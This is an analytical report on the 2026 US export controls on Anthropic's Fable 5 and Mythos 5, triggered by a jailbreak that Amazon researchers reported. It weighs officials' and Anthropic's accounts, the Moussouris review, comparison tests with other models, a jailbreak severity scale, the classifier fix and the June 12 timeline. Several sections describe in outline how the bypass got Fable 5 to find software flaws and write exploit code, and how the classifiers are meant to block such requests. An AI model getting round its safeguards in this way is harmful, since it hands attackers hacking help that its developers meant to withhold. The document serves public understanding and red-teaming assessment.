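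In June, Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding. In an October filing that mentioned the order, Anthropic also warned that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" for its positions on AI safety, a phrase that Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) took from Axios. Anthropic had not necessarily changed its mind about the order, since companies write risk factors broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic didn't name Trump, and none of these reports quotes it as telling investors that the order was retaliation.

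Anthropic warned in the filing that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny, according to Stanciuc. On the cover pages, Anthropic also described a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", a description that would fit Amazon. None of the press accounts of the filing mentions a passage connecting Amazon with the June order.

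## The administration's answer: a trusted partner's warning and a company that would not act

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, made the government's side public in a post on X on Saturday, June 13, the day after Anthropic's statement. Sacks wrote that a highly credible, trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it "reluctantly" issued the export control after Amodei refused. Sacks added that officials valued Anthropic's technology, thought the problem should be easy to solve, and wanted Fable 5 back on general release once Anthropic solved it.

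People close to Anthropic deny that Amodei refused. But parts of Sacks's other argument, about who was responsible for the safeguards, hold up whether or not Amodei refused.

### The argument from Anthropic's own warnings

Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public in April because of its hacking ability, and Sacks wrote that the company had also lobbied for the government to regulate it as a cyberweapon. A bypass of Fable 5's guardrails could therefore give the public some of what Anthropic had withheld. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks rejected the defence that the bypass was minor, arguing that one that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is difficult to describe as anything other than serious. He also argued that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety by keeping the model online.

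This is a good argument, partly because it rests on Anthropic's own claims that Mythos was dangerous, so nobody has to trust the administration's technical judgement to accept that premise. Taking Fable 5 offline for a few days over a false alarm would also do less harm, in lost money and customers' patience for Anthropic, than ignoring a real alarm while attackers used the model to get exploits they could keep. And the warning came from a company that owned part of Anthropic and sold its models, which gave officials some reason to think it wasn't inventing a problem.

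However, Sacks assumed that the jailbreak gave access to the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's April warning was about a model without Fable 5's safeguards, and a company can consistently believe that such a model is dangerous and that one gap in the safeguards is small. The strength of his charge therefore depends on what Amazon's researchers got the model to do.

Even a small gap is worth closing, and Anthropic eventually trained a classifier to close this one. Sacks's argument strongly supports asking the company to fix the jailbreak, but it gives much less support to demanding that Anthropic withdraw the model within hours if it couldn't.

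### How Sacks knew

Sacks had been the White House's AI and crypto czar, and by June he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He began his post by saying that he had had "a number of conversations with folks inside and outside government" and was setting out what he believed to be true, so his account of the calls with Amodei was secondhand. Axios did not mention him when it later listed the agencies and officials involved in the technical talks that followed.

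Sacks's account was secondhand, but it is close to what senior White House officials told Politico. They said they had imposed the controls as a last resort, after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. Sacks was also a long-standing critic of the company. The previous October, as Herrera and Nolan recalled, he had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was stoking fear of AI to get rules that suited it, and before that he had called it "woke".

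He did not name the trusted partner in the post. But on the same day, a person close to the White House told the news site Semafor that Amazon had flagged the jailbreak and that Jassy had been in contact with the administration.

Sacks gave a longer account on the June 19 episode of *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. According to Shortform's summary of the episode, *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026), he named Amazon as the company that found the jailbreak and reported it to the administration. The summary doesn't mention Jassy. It says Sacks also described a personal call in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Amodei to take the model down temporarily for national security reasons. Sacks does not appear to have claimed he was on the call.

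In the post, Sacks gave the jailbreak and the refusal as the reasons for the order. On the podcast, according to Shortform, he added that officials had already lost confidence in Anthropic because it had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos without consulting the White House. One was SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials suspected of having ties to China, though the company denies this. If Sacks's account is right, Amazon's warning reached people who already doubted Anthropic's judgement, and they may have been less willing to accept its assurance that the jailbreak was minor.

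Part of the summary is misleading about the order of events. It describes Amodei as continuing to play down the problem after Bessent's call, and gives as an example Anthropic's blog post arguing that not every jailbreak is significant. It then turns to the export control letter, but Anthropic published the post after receiving that letter. The post may have annoyed officials, but it cannot have been a reason for the order. It is unclear whether Sacks or the summariser made the mistake.

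### Security reasons and complaints about attitude

Unnamed officials told reporters, often in the same conversation, that the order was a response both to what Fable 5 could do in the wrong hands and to how Anthropic had behaved towards the government.

The formal reason was security. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it was using its powers over technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency, according to a news report on the office website of Rep. Liccardo, a California Democrat. The official who told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level also said that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release, Nolan reported.

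Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the most alarming description of the jailbreak. It reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If true, this would make the order easy to defend, but the claim is much stronger than Anthropic's description of the finding, and Fox Business didn't say which official made it or what the evidence was. Axios had reported only that at least five other companies called officials, not that they had found the workaround too.

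Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that financial institutions had warned Bessent that advanced models could expose the systems banks use to send each other money. One of these systems, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in transfers in the first quarter of 2026. In April, Bessent met the Fed's chair and the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos. These concerns help explain why White House officials would send Jassy to the Treasury Secretary about a software problem.

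Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in its response to the problem had led to the controls, and that it had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. An administration official told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance after its earlier fights with the government, and now regretted it. "They screwed us," the official said. The same official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had disclosed the possibility on launch day, and the government had helped to test the safeguards.

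A White House official was more apologetic, telling Axios that the administration had not wanted this outcome and cared most about innovation, but that "our hands were tied." That last claim is hard to take literally, because no law required the Commerce Department to issue the order, and Axios's sources described it as a blunt instrument that the government had used in haste.

Some of these complaints bear on security. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's position was initially "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue." If the company took that position, the hole would have stayed open, and officials would have had a practical reason to step in. The source's other complaint, that Anthropic and the administration "speak in different languages", would not have given them such a reason.

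Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test. But the order was voluntary. According to S&P Global (2026), it told federal agencies to set up a framework under which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration had tried to keep the order from being regulatory, CyberScoop reported. In late June, Mueller reported that the talks over Fable 5 might delay the order's implementation, so there was probably not much of a framework for Anthropic to violate on June 12.

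Officials may have meant that Anthropic broke the spirit of the arrangement by not cooperating when the government raised a concern. Expecting cooperation is reasonable, though it makes the framework less voluntary than it sounds. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department undersecretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the pathway in the executive order.

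One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the answer might be an attitude fix, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy." A change in attitude would not fix a dangerous security flaw, so the remark suggests that the dispute was partly about Anthropic's conduct. But a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that two federal agencies had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made it do more work. Most likely, officials had a real security concern, and their irritation with Anthropic made them less patient.

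Sacks had written that anyone connecting the export control with Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government was wrong, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it harder for the administration to keep the two issues separate. According to the legal and national security site Lawfare, he celebrated the order by recalling that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out. "Every passing day proves why that was the right move," he wrote. But Hegseth had no reported part in the decision, so his reaction is poor evidence of why others made it.

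### What Trump said about Amazon

President Trump discussed the affair in an interview that Axios (2026) published on June 19, a week after the order. The interviewer, Marc Caputo, asked whether he saw Anthropic or its chief executive as a national security threat. Trump answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." Axios's headline was that Trump had called Anthropic a threat, while Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) led with his view that it was not one now.

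Trump had met Amodei at the G7 summit in France that week and found him "nice" and "smart". He praised Amodei for responding "very quickly", which he attributed to the "tremendous liability" involved. He added that people "get put in prison immediately for that", without explaining what "that" meant. He would not rule out using the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry, but said he was not sure he would have to.

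The "very quickly" in this praise does not fit well with Sacks's account, in which Amodei refused to act until he had a formal order. Trump may have been thinking of what Anthropic did after the order, when it had both models offline by 10 p.m. and engineers in Washington that weekend. Burg (2026), in *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat*, quotes a fuller answer that fits this reading. Trump said that "we didn't like what they were doing" and that so far Anthropic had behaved very responsibly in response to the administration's request.

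Then he turned to the source of the warning:

> "It was a competitor and a part owner that turned Anthropic in."

He added that they disliked Anthropic's conduct and were very worried. Trump does not name Amazon in the words Axios quotes, but Axios, which conducted the interview, explained that he was talking about the concerns Amazon had raised. Amazon fits the description because it has a large stake in Anthropic and develops competing models. Google also fits, but no report has identified it as the source of the warning.

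If so, this is the clearest on-record confirmation of Amazon's role from anyone in government. A US official later said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei on June 12 at Trump's direction, so the president was in a position to know where the warning had come from. The phrase "turned Anthropic in" also suggests that Amazon took the initiative, but Amazon's spokesperson described the company's dealings with governments differently.

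Trump's confirmation is limited. He did not mention Jassy or a phone call, and he did not say that the government would have left Fable 5 alone without the warning. He spoke after six days of headlines about Amazon and may have been repeating what he had read. He also often speaks imprecisely.

### Cabinet members and Congress

Bessent reportedly took Jassy's call, so he could settle the question of what happened more easily than anyone else in government. In late June he told the Economic Club of New York that he was "one of the point people on our AI policy" and that he thought about AI every day. Mueller, who reported the remarks, quoted nothing from him about Amazon, and the Treasury did not comment for her story.

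The remaining details come from unnamed sources, who disagree about which official first heard about the jailbreak. One told Axios that it was Bessent, while Herrera and Nolan report that White House officials heard first. In both accounts, Jassy told Bessent, so the difference matters little for Amazon's role.

Lutnick, who signed the order, has talked about Anthropic more than once but does not seem to have discussed Jassy. When he lifted the controls, he wrote on X that the government had been working with the company to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). In September, Mike Allen of Axios asked him whether he trusted Amodei. He answered, "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*).

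Lutnick ended by saying the answer was yes. The next day he shared a stage at a G20 meeting in North Carolina with another Anthropic founder, Tom Brown, who had helped to repair relations. Brown used the occasion to praise a post by Trump about data centres. "They've done what we asked" could refer to the technical fixes, but "back on the right side" sounds more like a comment about a wayward ally.

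Cairncross also took part in the technical talks and spoke with Brown several times on the weekend after the order. He has spoken publicly about the executive order, but no public remarks from him about Amazon's warning have surfaced. White House representatives did not respond to repeated requests from Herrera and Nolan.

At a July budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked Kessler directly about the Journal's report that Jassy had raised concerns before the order. He would neither confirm nor deny it, according to S&P Global. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of letting the model spread.

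That does not rule out a role for Jassy's call, though many people would hear it as a denial. Jassy could have alerted officials to the jailbreak, and they could then have evaluated the risk and based the order on their findings. When Jayapal pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. S&P Global does not report that he gave a date for any evaluation. The US official who spoke to Axios in July said the government had run its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", which suggests that something, most likely Amazon's warning, had alerted it first.

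## How serious the Amazon finding was

Neither the government nor Anthropic disputes that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials thought this showed that the public had access to dangerous hacking abilities, while Anthropic considered it routine defensive work that cheaper models already do.

The Amazon report doesn't appear to have been published, so outsiders can't read it to settle the argument. TechCrunch noted in June that the paper was not public and asked readers for information about it (*Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models*, 2026). The hosts of the podcast Security Conversations spent about 15 minutes of an episode with Katie Moussouris discussing why it hadn't been released. Moussouris, who read it at Anthropic's request,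 believed she was the only outside expert who had. Everyone else known to have had access, at Amazon, at Anthropic or in the government, had a stake in the outcome.

### The government's evidence

A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof", according to the copy of the story published as *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Few organisations are better qualified to judge a hacking tool, but the agency had less than a day, because Jassy raised the finding on Thursday and officials were pressing Anthropic to withdraw the model by early Friday afternoon. That was long enough to confirm that the bypass worked, but perhaps not to learn how far it could go, and the official did not say which of these had been proved. The agency was also hardly neutral,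 since it was reportedly pushing for export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out.

The later assessments are better evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. By then the agencies had more time to work and technical staff from Anthropic present. But they could have rejected an inadequate fix even for a minor problem, so their verdict doesn't show how dangerous they thought the original problem was.

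Neither agency has published its results. The Center for AI Safety noted that, days after the June executive order on AI, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations. Public accounts of the two agencies' views therefore come from unnamed officials or from Anthropic.

Some descriptions of the finding were much more alarming. Fox Business reported a full unlocking of Mythos, while sources made the lesser claim to Axios that Amazon had reached portions of Mythos that posed a national security threat. Confusion over names may explain part of this. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so anyone who gets a forbidden answer out of Fable 5 has literally got it from Mythos, but hasn't necessarily unlocked everything Mythos can do. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos stood out because it could find several flaws and chain them into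 an attack by itself, and that the technique Moussouris described did not unlock this ability.

The most serious claim came from Semafor, which reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), it was unclear how officials had reached that suspicion or what evidence they had. If they were right, it would settle whether adversaries could find the technique. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the AI blogger thezvi concluded from The Verge's reporting that the story came from confusion with the earlier dispute about a telecommunications company's access to Mythos. On the available evidence, the claim deserves little weight.

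### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic tested other models and reported that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Those three also reproduced the exploit demonstration, as did the five other models Anthropic tried: GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Kimi's result matters most for an export control because the Commerce Department has no power to withdraw a Chinese model.

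Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, and it didn't publish the prompts, code or success rates outsiders would need to repeat the tests. It wrote that "many" weaker models found the flaws, without saying whether any failed. But Amazon and the government had the same report and could have run the same models, so a false claim would have been easy to catch. Neither appears to have challenged the results in public.

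The tests are good evidence that an attacker could have found elsewhere everything Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what someone else might have got by using the technique on harder targets.

### The Moussouris review and the open letter

Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the flaws in the test code were either already public or planted by the researchers, and that people had to take several manual steps to turn the model's output into working test scripts. She considered this ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass".

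She is well qualified to judge. She set up the first bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders to report flaws) at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she already had firm views about export controls on security tools. She had spent years helping to win exemptions for defensive work under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology.

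Some in the administration regarded her as a partisan, but that doesn't affect her account of what the document contains, and thezvi had seen nobody claim that she was lying or mistaken about it. She described scripts for testing repairs, which is a little milder than Anthropic's later description of code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two may well be the same material. She said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that the scripts could be turned into proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack would work.

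Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. Kahn counted about 100 signatories on June 15, including people at Nvidia, Google and Adobe. A day later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150. According to SC Media, the signatories argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which they thought should not count as an offensive ability.

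Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is not an independent check on the report's contents. It is better evidence of what rival models could do, because many of the signatories worked with them. The signatories also had a stake in the matter, because the order had made their jobs harder.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that the signatories also made a broader claim, that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic disagrees and maintains that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. If Anthropic is right, Fable 5's safeguards were restricting access to a capability that weaker models don't offer, so it matters a good deal whether they hold. The signatories' narrower point about code review doesn't depend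 on who is right about this.

### A failed guardrail or a gain for attackers

The two sides could agree on every fact in the Amazon report and still disagree about the risk. Sacks, who rejected calling the bypass minor, and the officials who thought they had proof focused on whether a guardrail had failed. In a plain sense one had, because Fable 5 refused a request and the researchers then got much the same help another way. Anthropic and Moussouris judged the risk by what an attacker would gain, which they said was nothing new.

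thezvi, who thinks there was no jailbreak, nevertheless gave the best version of the government's case. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, it is no comfort that it only ate flowers, because the bear was out. Amazon's researchers had tested the model on simple flaws, so finding simple flaws was all they could have shown. On this view it is beside the point that Haiku can find them too.

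Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique had only got into the safety margin, where a user is still far from anything dangerous.

A post Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned makes this reply less convincing. It lists in detail what the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic treats finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and blocks only part of that work. It treats finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find as high-risk, and Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. But a request often doesn't show which kind of flaw the code contains, because nobody knows until the model has looked. A technique that gets past the classifiers when the flaws are easy to find might also work when they are hard to find. The classifiers also check the model's answers, which may catch some of these cases, but Anthropic hasn't published a test showing how many.

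The same list classes exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that a weaker model could write. By that standard, Fable 5 seemingly should have withheld the one piece of exploit code, although Anthropic described the whole finding as routine defensive work. Anthropic's stated aim is to block the automatic generation of exploits, so the amount of human effort involved may explain the difference between the list and its description of the finding.

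thezvi proposed an experiment that would answer the bear argument. Testers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Some would then attack it with Fable 5, using Amazon's technique and without knowing where to look, and others would try with the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the bypass gave attackers no real help. The government may have done something like this in its own tests, but no such result is public.

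### The finding on Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic's proposed severity scale, which Amazon helped to draft, adds up scores on four criteria to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale can't show who was right, because Anthropic is a party to the dispute and led the drafting, but it does show which claims the dispute depends on.

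The finding scores zero on **capability gain** over existing tools if Anthropic's comparison tests are right. Under the draft rules, a zero on this measure ends the scoring and makes the whole finding informational. If the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, as Fox Business reported, the finding would get the maximum score on this measure.

The baseline changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Jailbreaking a model into finding it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same behaviour now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. An example of the June 2026 baseline comes from Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker. He told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" at a demonstration that week.

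Amazon's later position is also consistent with a low score. AWS most wanted the guardrails to keep "deep vulnerability research" from adversaries, and finding flaws that were already public or deliberately planted falls far short of that.

**Breadth** is less favourable to Anthropic. On June 12 it called the jailbreak narrow and said it concerned one specific codebase. Under the draft, a technique scores zero for breadth only if it works on a single vulnerability, and Amazon's worked on several. Moussouris's defence suggests an even higher score, since she argued that this was the sort of help defenders need with any code, from any capable model. But finding flaws is only one part of an attack. Nothing in her account suggests that the technique also got Fable 5 to write malware, hide from security software or move through a victim's network. The officials' claims imply a high score only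 if the bypass worked for those tasks too.

The evidence on **ease of weaponization** is mixed. The manual steps that Moussouris described would slow an attacker down and lower the score. But Anthropic had also defended itself by calling the jailbreak relatively simple, and more people can use a simple technique. Under this heading, the draft counts only skill in prompting a model, not skill in hacking. Amazon's technique seems to have needed little prompting skill, so the government can reasonably argue for a middling score or higher.

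The government has the stronger case on **discoverability**. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, so could foreign adversaries. The draft gives a technique zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which would describe Amazon's on June 11. But a technique that is easy enough to find gets full marks even if nobody has published it. By June 15 the question was moot, because Moussouris had described the method on her company's blog. That did no immediate harm, since Fable 5 was offline.

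The officials' claims are therefore at least arguable on three of the four criteria, but on Anthropic's scale those three don't count if the capability gain is zero. That rule is sensible when testers have measured capability gain thoroughly, because a jailbreak that produces only harmless output is harmless however easy or well known it is. It would be a bad rule for a jailbreak that testers had tried only on easy problems, and officials could fairly have said this was one.

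The draft also lets assessors raise a score if a jailbreak has no near-term fix. Moussouris had argued for leaving the model alone because the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Officials who agreed that it could not be fixed, but still thought it dangerous, would have had a reason to keep Fable 5 offline.

### The fix and what it cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model might give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only the specific technique in the Amazon report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a variant.

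The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms. Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses that its classifiers aren't meant to block, so the false alarms also affect programmers with no interest in hacking. This supports half of Moussouris's prediction, that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. On July 2, the day after Fable 5 came back, Moussouris published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

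Requests that the classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, which did as well as Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison tests. If those tests are right, the classifier would do almost nothing to stop someone repeating exactly what Amazon's researchers did. It improves security only if the technique could have gotten better results from Fable 5 than the researchers did, which was the government's worry. Anthropic may have built the classifier as a precaution, as a condition of getting its model back, or both.

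Lutnick's announcement gives a small hint of how the Commerce Department saw the finding. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion is the export-control term for technology reaching people who shouldn't have it, and "now" suggests that the department thought the risk had changed.

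Anthropic, however, wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the old safeguards, the government's own testers thought highly of protections that the Commerce Department had treated as inadequate on June 12. Anthropic's account and the US official's statement that CAISI rejected the company's first changes can both be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one gap that testers want closed. But the official and Anthropic each reported the part of CAISI's view that suited them, and CAISI has not published its own account.

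## Whether Anthropic refused to act on June 12

David Sacks's case against Anthropic depends on what was said in a few hours of phone calls on Friday, June 12. Sacks says officials resorted to export controls only because Dario Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5. People close to Anthropic say officials gave the company an ultimatum. Nobody has released a recording or transcript of the calls, but reporters have gathered enough of the timeline to check parts of both accounts.

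### The day in Eastern time

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet about Fable 5. Bessent joins remotely on his way to an event in Houston. | Cai and Haslett, citing administration and White House officials |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Amodei. | Cai and Haslett, citing a person close to Anthropic |
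| 1 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. | Axios, citing an Anthropic source |
| By about 1:15 p.m. | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials. | Cai and Haslett, citing the same person close to Anthropic |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out. | Calculated from the 1 p.m. call |
| Afternoon (exact times unknown) | Amodei takes part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. | Cai and Haslett, citing administration and White House officials |
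| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives. | Anthropic |
| Evening | Amodei calls Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick back about the letter. | Axios, citing a US official |
| About 10 p.m. | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are offline. | Herrera and Nolan |

Amodei may have been on the 1 p.m. call, or he may have joined a later one after colleagues took the first. Nobody has reported whether officials accepted the company's offer to make other senior leaders available in the meantime.

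Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick all spoke to Amodei. The senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that some of the calls also included Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, and three White House aides: staff secretary Will Scharf, deputy chief of staff Richard Walters and policy assistant Walker Barrett. Kessler's presence suggests that officials already had export controls in mind during the calls.

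### "Begging" for hours

In Politico's story, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, the senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". "Hours" is plausible, since four hours and 21 minutes passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, and three calls could have taken up much of that time.

Politico's description of a "24-hour effort" to persuade Anthropic is misleading. The count seems to start with Jassy's warning on Thursday, but no report describes anyone in government contacting the company about the jailbreak before about noon on Friday, less than five and a half hours before the letter.

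An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours "early Friday". If that means Friday morning, it conflicts with what other officials told Politico, that they tried to reach Amodei after the morning meeting. Lower-ranking staff could have talked earlier, but nobody else mentions it. Axios was paraphrasing the official and may have used "early" loosely, as 1 p.m. in Washington is 10 a.m. in San Francisco, so the phrase is poor evidence of a morning of negotiations.

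The word "begging" is harder to accept. After Politico published its story, one of the people close to Anthropic said there was "never any begging — or asking", only a declared deadline.

Anthropic probably did have a decision to make, though. Officials would not have needed three calls, involving two cabinet secretaries, just to announce a deadline. According to the senior White House official, Bessent told Amodei during one of the calls that he was making a "bad decision", which would be an odd thing to say if Amodei had nothing to decide. The remark also fits Sacks's later account that Bessent urged Amodei to take the model down temporarily.

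Only the government's side has described Bessent's remark. But no one at Anthropic is reported to have denied it, although the company's spokesperson flatly denied the claim about the wellness retreat in the same Politico story. Officials probably did press Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily and threaten him with consequences if he didn't.

### The 90-minute deadline

Axios, Politico and Fortune all attributed the 90-minute figure to unnamed people at or close to Anthropic, and they may have been talking to the same person. Politico's source said the White House set the deadline, while Herrera and Nolan wrote that the Commerce Department did.

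Even so, the deadline is probably real. The claim is specific, and officials who disputed much else about that day do not seem to have disputed it. The US official who later spoke to Axios said Lutnick had made clear to Amodei that the problem needed fixing fast, which is at least compatible with a deadline.

If the 90-minute deadline began at 1 p.m., it expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Officials may not have enforced it because Amodei was asking for more time, or the letter may not have been ready. The source may also have misremembered which call the deadline came on, since the letter arrived almost exactly 90 minutes after about 3:50.

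Either way, Anthropic had more than four hours between the first demand and the order, so the 90-minute figure makes the day sound more rushed than it was. People at Anthropic may still have felt that rushed, because nobody has reported that officials told the company it could have longer.

Accounts of the demand also differ. Anthropic's sources told Axios and Nolan that the company had to take the models down. Herrera, Nolan and Sacks describe a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Officials told Politico that they urged Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily and work with the government on the vulnerabilities.

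In practice these demands were much the same, because Anthropic could hardly have satisfied the government with a fix produced in an afternoon. The government did not accept one until the end of June. Anthropic might have managed a cruder fix that day, such as sending all code review requests to an older model, but there is no published account of either side suggesting this.

Anthropic took more than four and a half hours after the letter to switch the models off, about as long as the time between the first call and the letter. Anthropic spent some of that time working out what the order meant. According to the US official, Amodei called Lutnick back when he realised that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick confirmed that this was the goal. The delay therefore does not show how fast Anthropic's engineers could work, but it does suggest that 90 minutes was a tight deadline even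 for a willing company.

In the Anthropic source's version, the demand covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. This is also odd, because Amazon's finding concerned only Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody with access to Mythos 5 needed a jailbreak to use its hacking abilities. Officials may not have separated the two models, or they may have been thinking of the earlier dispute over which organisations had access to Mythos. The source may also have summarised the call loosely, since the officials in Politico's account talk about pulling one model. But if the demand did cover both, fixing Fable 5 would not have fully met it.

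### How much Anthropic knew

The person who disputed the claim of begging also told Politico that the deadline came with "no details on the actual threat". That may well be true of the 1 p.m. call, but it can't be true of the whole afternoon.

On the calls, Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than a broader jailbreak that would remove all the guardrails. Other Anthropic officials argued that the bypass was relatively simple and that people could do the same with other models, according to Axios. They could not have made those arguments without some idea of what the bypass was. In its statement that night, Anthropic acknowledged that the government had given it verbal evidence of the technique.

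Anthropic called the finding minor but also complained about missing details, and the two claims are slightly hard to reconcile. It had no good basis for calling the finding minor if it knew very little about it, and the complaint is misleading if it knew a lot.

The most charitable explanation is that Anthropic understood the technique, perhaps from Amazon, but not why the government considered it a national security threat. Amodei could reasonably have wanted to hear what proof officials had before withdrawing a product, and Politico reports that he asked for more time and information. Axios (2026), a newsletter from the following Monday, cites an Anthropic source who said the company asked about the threat "so we could remediate it" but the government held firm. Officials may have had classified material they could not share, but none has given that as the reason.

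### What Anthropic refused

The accusation that Amodei refused could mean that he would not withdraw the model, would not fix it, or did not accept that it needed fixing. The evidence for each is quite different.

Anthropic did refuse to withdraw the model, at least on the terms it was offered. Politico reported that Amodei made no commitment to pull it, and the senior White House official said Amodei had told them he was unwilling to. Fable 5 was still running when the 90 minutes expired and when the letter arrived. The government had asked for a prompt withdrawal, and Anthropic withdrew nothing until it had a legal order. Amodei might object to the word "refused", because asking for more time is different from saying no.

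Anthropic's side has not directly denied this. The source close to the company told Axios that it "did not refuse to resolve the issue", which answers a different accusation. In its statement that night, Anthropic argued against a recall.

Albergotti paraphrased Sacks as claiming that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak. The evidence for this is much weaker. Sacks was repeating what others had told him. The best support comes from the source familiar with the administration's thinking who told Axios that Anthropic wasn't going to do anything. But that source was describing the company's position "at the outset", so it may have changed during the afternoon.

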